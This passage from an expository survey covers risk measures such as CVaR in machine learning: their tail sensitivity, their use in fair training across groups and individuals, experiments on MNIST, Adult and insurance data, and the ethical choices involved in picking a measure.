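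So the conjecture is right about the extremes, but greater tail sensitivity doesn't always mean slower convergence, since χ² is more sensitive than CVaR and converges at the same rate. In *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012) had described a related trade-off between a measure's sensitivity and the stability of its estimates, and proposed an index for comparing measures by this trade-off.

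These results concern the risk of a fixed model, whereas training involves choosing among many models. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) credits Duchi and Namkoong (2021) with proving that robust training with a fixed ε can achieve a sharp minimax bound, a worst-case guarantee that no other method can substantially improve. It adds that the robust loss still seems too conservative in practice.

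All these rates also assume that the sample represents the population. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail when past decisions hide some outcomes, as when a hospital loses track of patients who go elsewhere for treatment. In one example, outcomes are known for 25 per cent of people, half of them 0 and half 1. One model always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. Depending on the hidden outcomes, the first model's CVaR at 0.5 could be 0.25 and the second's 1, or the other way round. More data of the same kind would never show which model is safer.

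Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when failures are too rare to appear in testing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that fails on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no failure, but ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. Reweighting the test results cannot reveal such failures. Developers can instead score how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure and extrapolate from the highest scores, assuming a roughly exponential tail. When Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the worst score for all eleven language models.

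### When gains offset losses

Even with perfect data, most coherent risk measures are in one sense insensitive to large losses. Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, propose a test for financial positions, which can bring gains as well as losses. If a position can lose money at all, scaling it up far enough should make its risk positive, and so unacceptable. They show that expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, fails this test.

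Suppose a bet loses 1 with a probability of 0.01 and otherwise gains 1. Counting gains as negative losses, its CVaR at 0.95 is −0.6. If the stakes are a million times higher, positive homogeneity makes the CVaR −600,000, so the bet is rated as even better, although it now has a 1 per cent chance of losing a million. Herdegen and colleagues prove that among risk measures with positive homogeneity and translation equivariance, only the largest loss avoids this problem. The χ² and Kullback-Leibler measures therefore have it too, and at ε = 1 they give the original bet risks of −0.78 and −0.29.

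The objection matters less for supervised learning, where losses are usually non-negative. Herdegen and colleagues show that expected shortfall passes the test when a position can only lose. The objection matters more in reinforcement learning, where a system can collect rewards on most attempts and occasionally do great damage. The entropic risk measure, log E[exp(X)], passes the full test but is not positively homogeneous. It accepts the bet at its original size but rejects it once the stakes are more than about 4.6 times higher.

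## Fairness between people and groups, and what the experiments show

A risk measure can combine the losses of groups as well as those of individual people. Williamson and Menon proposed combining group losses this way to train fair classifiers. An engineer picks a sensitive feature, such as gender or race, and computes the average loss within each group. A risk measure then combines the group losses, whereas ordinary training would average them.

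Suppose three groups of equal size have average losses of 1, 2 and 6 under one model and 3.5 each under another.

| Model | Group losses | Average | CVaR at 1/3 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 1, 2, 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Even | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Expected risk minimization selects the uneven model. CVaR at level 1/3 averages the worst two thirds of the losses, here 2 and 6, and selects the even model. The ranking reverses once the level passes 0.2.

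Williamson and Menon call a model perfectly fair if every group has the same average loss. The practical meaning depends on the loss function. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, perfect fairness means equal error rates. A lender could meet that standard while wrongly refusing loans to one group and wrongly granting them to another, so the loss function has to reflect which errors matter.

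A model trained on a finite sample will rarely be perfectly fair on new data, so Williamson and Menon penalise departures from equality. They write the risk measure as a mean plus a deviation:

R(L) = E[L] + D(L).

L stands for the group losses, weighted by group size. D(L) is 0 when the losses are all equal and positive otherwise. For the uneven model, CVaR at 1/3 is 3 + 1, where 3 is the average loss and 1 is D(L). Multiplying D(L) in this sum by a number λ between 0 and 1 gives a mixture of the average and the original risk measure, with weights 1 − λ and λ.

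### Seven axioms for group losses

Williamson and Menon define a fairness risk measure by seven axioms. Six of them are already familiar: the four axioms of coherence, with convexity in place of subadditivity, a technical continuity condition, and law invariance. Some of them have new justifications when the losses belong to groups:

- Convexity: the risk of a mixture of two sets of group losses is at most the same mixture of their risks. Together with positive homogeneity, this is equivalent to subadditivity. Without it, an engineer could lower the measured risk just by dividing people into smaller groups.
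- Positive homogeneity: measuring losses in different units does not change which model is best. Williamson and Menon call this desirable but not essential.
- Translation equivariance: adding the same constant to every loss leaves the deviation unchanged.
- Law invariance: it does not matter which group has which loss.

The seventh axiom is aversity, which requires R(L) to be greater than E[L] whenever the group losses differ. This excludes the plain average.

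The standard deviation is an obvious candidate for D. It is convex, but it can violate monotonicity, as an earlier example showed. Monotonicity holds only if the deviation never exceeds the gap between the largest loss and the average. Williamson and Menon exclude the standard deviation for a different reason, mistakenly saying that it is not convex.

### Training with group CVaR

For n groups, Williamson and Menon apply the threshold formula for CVaR to the group losses and minimise it over the model f and the threshold c:

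c + 1/(n(1 − α)) · Σ max(L_s(f) − c, 0).

L_s(f) is the average loss of group s in the training data, and the sum runs over all groups. Groups with losses below the threshold add nothing to the sum, so training concentrates on the others. The formula gives each group equal weight, whatever its size, but an engineer can choose different weights.

The expression is convex if each person's loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Directly penalising the difference between two groups' losses can destroy convexity. Earlier methods preserved it by using a linear loss to compare groups.

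Williamson and Menon tested the method on a synthetic dataset and on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The sensitive feature in Adult was gender. They trained linear classifiers at nine levels of CVaR, from 0.1 to 0.9, over 100 random splits with 80 per cent of the data for training. To measure unfairness, they compared the share of people in each group who received a positive prediction, among those who should have received one.

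As the level rose, this gap shrank and accuracy fell. On one split, they also compared the trade-off with that of an existing method for fair training and found the results competitive. They present the results as graphs, without a table of values, and say more extensive experiments are needed.

Two groups are also a weak test of CVaR. When the groups have equal weights, CVaR at any level of 0.5 or above is the larger of the two group losses, so five of the nine levels used on Adult define the same training objective.

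### Harsanyi and Rawls

Williamson and Menon connect the two ends of the CVaR scale, the average and the largest loss, to two theories of justice. With equal group weights, they identify the average with the economist John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who judges a society without knowing which position in it they will occupy. Minimising the largest group loss follows the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle of judging an arrangement by how the worst-off fare. In the example, Harsanyi's observer would choose the uneven model, and someone applying Rawls's principle would choose the even one.

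The maximum is hard to check when there are many groups. Five features with four values each define 1,024 combinations, and some may contain very few people. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023), Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues studied how much data an auditor needs to detect unequal performance in a finished model. Finding the largest gap with random samples takes a number of samples proportional to the number of groups. A test based on CVaR needs a number at most proportional to the square root of the number of groups. For 1,024 groups, the square root is 32, which is multiplied by a constant that depends on the size of the gap. However, a model may pass the CVaR test even if it treats a small share of groups badly.

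### From groups to individuals

Group averages can also hide severe losses. Suppose the 100 people in the earlier example belong to two groups of 50, and each group includes one person with a loss of 25.5 under model B. Both groups then have an average loss of 1. Under every fairness risk measure, model B counts as perfectly fair and gets the same score as model A, which gives everyone a loss of 1.

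The alternative is to apply the risk measure to individual losses, as if each person were a separate group. CVaR at 0.95 then again rates model B as far worse than model A. Fröhlich and Williamson's *Tailoring to the Tails* describes a tail event in a fairness context as a person who receives an extreme loss. Their *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities* recommends using individual losses when the relevant groups are unknown, or when a regulator forbids decisions based on group membership. It gives the example of a self-driving car trained mostly without snow, whose engineers may not know in advance which conditions will cause trouble.

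This approach also protects groups that nobody has named. CVaR at 0.95 is the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses, so it is at least as high as the average loss of any group containing 5 per cent or more of the population. For other coherent risk measures and non-negative losses, the average loss of a group with a share t of the population is at most R(X)/φ(t). If φ(t) = √t, the limit for a group containing 1 per cent of the population is ten times the overall risk.

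CVaR of individual losses was used before the work on fairness. Williamson and Menon point out that it appears in the ν-support vector machine, a classifier that Williamson helped develop in 2000.

### Experiments with CVaR and mixtures

Fröhlich and Williamson ran three kinds of experiment for *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*. They compared the average with CVaR at levels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and with mixtures of the average and CVaR at 0.7. They chose simple models so that they could more easily attribute differences in the results to the risk measures.

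Fröhlich and Williamson tested CVaR on image compression using MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They compressed each image to 50 numbers with a linear method and measured the squared error of the reconstruction. They trained on 6,000 images, tested on 54,000, and repeated the experiment 25 times with different random splits. Moderate levels of CVaR reduced the largest errors substantially and hardly affected the average error. At a level of 0.8, the average error was clearly higher.

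They also measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all losses are equal and 1 when one case has the entire loss. It was highest for models trained on the average loss and fell as the risk measure became more tail-sensitive. The coefficient doesn't reflect the overall level of loss, since doubling every loss leaves it unchanged. It is also nearly the same for model B (0.49) and model C (0.475). Fröhlich and Williamson prefer to plot CVaR at every level, which shows the average and the tail together.

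The next experiment tested digit classification, with each of the ten digits as a group. The training set had 5,000 examples of the most common digit and 826 of the rarest, while the test set was roughly balanced. Over 50 runs with the class sizes reassigned at random, the risk measures raised average accuracy across the digits and made the accuracies more equal. The gain in average accuracy was small in absolute terms, since the plotted averages all lie between about 88 and 91 per cent.

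Both could improve because the training data differed from the test data. The most common digit had about 21 per cent of the weight in ordinary training and the rarest had 3.5 per cent, but each made up about 10 per cent of the test set. Putting more weight on difficult digits partly corrected this mismatch. An engineer who expected it could have given the digits equal weight, but Fröhlich and Williamson compared their results only with ordinary training.

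**Wine quality.** The third experiment showed that balancing the data does not always remove a gap in error between groups. A small neural network predicted ratings of red and white wines from 11 measurements, such as acidity and alcohol content. The training data contained 1,279 wines of each colour, yet predictions for white wines had larger errors. Over 50 runs, the risk measures narrowed the gap but slightly raised the average of the two groups' errors, so predictions for red wines must have become less accurate, whether or not those for white wines improved.

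These experiments support the general case for replacing the average, but they do not test the measures from *Tailoring to the Tails*. That paper contains no experiments and refers to earlier ones, including these. The tested measures can multiply an example's weight by at most 5, whereas with 6,000 training images, a risk measure with φ(t) = √t could multiply the weight of the worst image by as much as 77. The tests also provide no evidence on whether the choice of extension matters, because CVaR and its mixture with the average each have a φ with only one extension.

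Fröhlich and Williamson used all the training data at every step. Engineers usually train large models on small random batches, where estimates of the tail vary much more. Fröhlich and Williamson call using risk measures in that setting problematic.

### Can equality make people worse off?

Moving from the uneven model to the even one raises the losses of two groups from 1 and 2 to 3.5, and lowers the third group's loss from 6 to 3.5. Two thirds of people are worse off, and the average loss rises from 3 to 3.5. The axioms do not rule out this outcome, and a critic could object that it is a poor kind of fairness.

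Monotonicity and translation equivariance rule out preferring a model that is worse for every group, because together they imply that if every loss rises by at least some amount, the risk rises by at least that amount too. But if the risk is the largest loss, it is 6 both for group losses of 1, 2 and 6 and for a loss of 6 in every group, although the second result harms two groups and helps nobody. A mixture that includes the average gives the first result a lower risk.

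The guarantee also covers only the losses that the engineer applies the risk measure to. A model that performs better for every group in the training data can still perform worse on new data.

### Who chooses φ?

Fröhlich and Williamson describe φ as a personal choice that may express an attitude to risk or an ethical view. If φ(0.01) = 0.1, for example, a loss of 1 for one person in a hundred is as bad as a loss of 0.1 for everyone.

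Two designers may disagree about this and look for a neutral way to combine their views. Fröhlich and Williamson prove a theorem about interpolation, a general method for constructing one measure between two others. If the designers start with φ₀ and φ₁, the combined measure has

φ(t) = ψ(φ₀(t), φ₁(t)),

where the function ψ depends on the rule for combining them. The result always lies between the two original values, and it equals them wherever the designers agree.

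The theorem does not determine which ψ to use. Suppose one designer chooses the average, so φ₀(0.01) = 0.01, and the other chooses φ₁(t) = √t, so φ₁(0.01) = 0.1. The arithmetic mean gives 0.055 and the geometric mean gives 0.032. Both rules treat the designers equally, but they give the same harm different weights. Fröhlich and Williamson show that there are essentially as many rules as there are choices of φ, and conclude that no easy mechanical method can settle the disagreement. The designers could still negotiate or vote, but they would be making another ethical choice.

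### What aggregate measures miss about individuals

Fröhlich and Williamson (2023), in *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning*, use the history of insurance to examine how people relate to the groups others place them in. An insurer predicts claims from features such as age and sets a premium, much as a classifier predicts an outcome. Premiums can follow solidarity, where everyone contributes equally to the pool, or actuarial fairness, where each person pays according to their own expected risk.

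In practice, insurers have estimated that risk from group averages. Feminist campaigners in the United States objected to premiums based on gender, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that even a true generalization about a class could not justify treating its members differently. Insurers have since moved towards using data on individual behaviour, such as how fast someone drives. This raises the question of which risks a person is responsible for.

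Group risk measures have the same weakness as group premiums, because they represent each person by a group average. Using individual losses avoids this, but a law-invariant risk measure still does not depend on who suffers a loss or why. If two groups exchange their losses, the risk stays the same, even if one of them has a history of unfair treatment. Unequal group weights can change that, but someone has to justify them. Fröhlich and Williamson argue that fairness cannot be reduced to a mathematical issue and requires attention to social context, including responsibility.

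### Later work on groups and classes

*Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) builds on the link that Williamson and Menon made and applies risk measures at three levels. The first level combines individual losses within each group and class, the second combines the groups within a class, and the third combines the classes. At each level, the measure adds a penalty for losses above the average. The full construction remains coherent.

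They tested it on Adult and on data about public health insurance coverage, running each test 100 times. For the coverage data, they trained on 20,000 people from California and tested in eight states, including California. The table shows the lowest group's rate of correct positive predictions divided by the highest group's, so 1 means equal rates.

| Data and groups | Ordinary linear classifier | Nested risk measures |
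|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.833 | 0.953 |
| Adult, race | 0.743 | 0.876 |
| Coverage, race | 0.747 | 0.819 |
| Coverage, sex and race combined | 0.565 | 0.665 |

On Adult, the F1 score, a common measure of classification quality, also improved slightly. In the coverage results, the score was higher than the ordinary classifier's in five states but lower in Florida, Georgia and Texas. In Texas, the score for race fell from 0.675 to 0.639.

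Dentcheva and Tian also checked whether greater equality between groups made treatment within them more uneven. Inequality within groups fell by about 3 to 6 per cent on Adult and by 10 to 11 per cent on the coverage data, compared with the ordinary classifier. The competing methods that imposed fairness constraints increased it slightly.

The penalty on differences between groups had a larger effect on some datasets than on others. On Adult, raising the penalty from 0 to its maximum increased the ratio for sex from 0.851 to 0.950. The same change had almost no effect on the coverage data, where the groups had similar rates of coverage to begin with. There, the gains in equality between groups came mainly from the penalty on differences between the classes.
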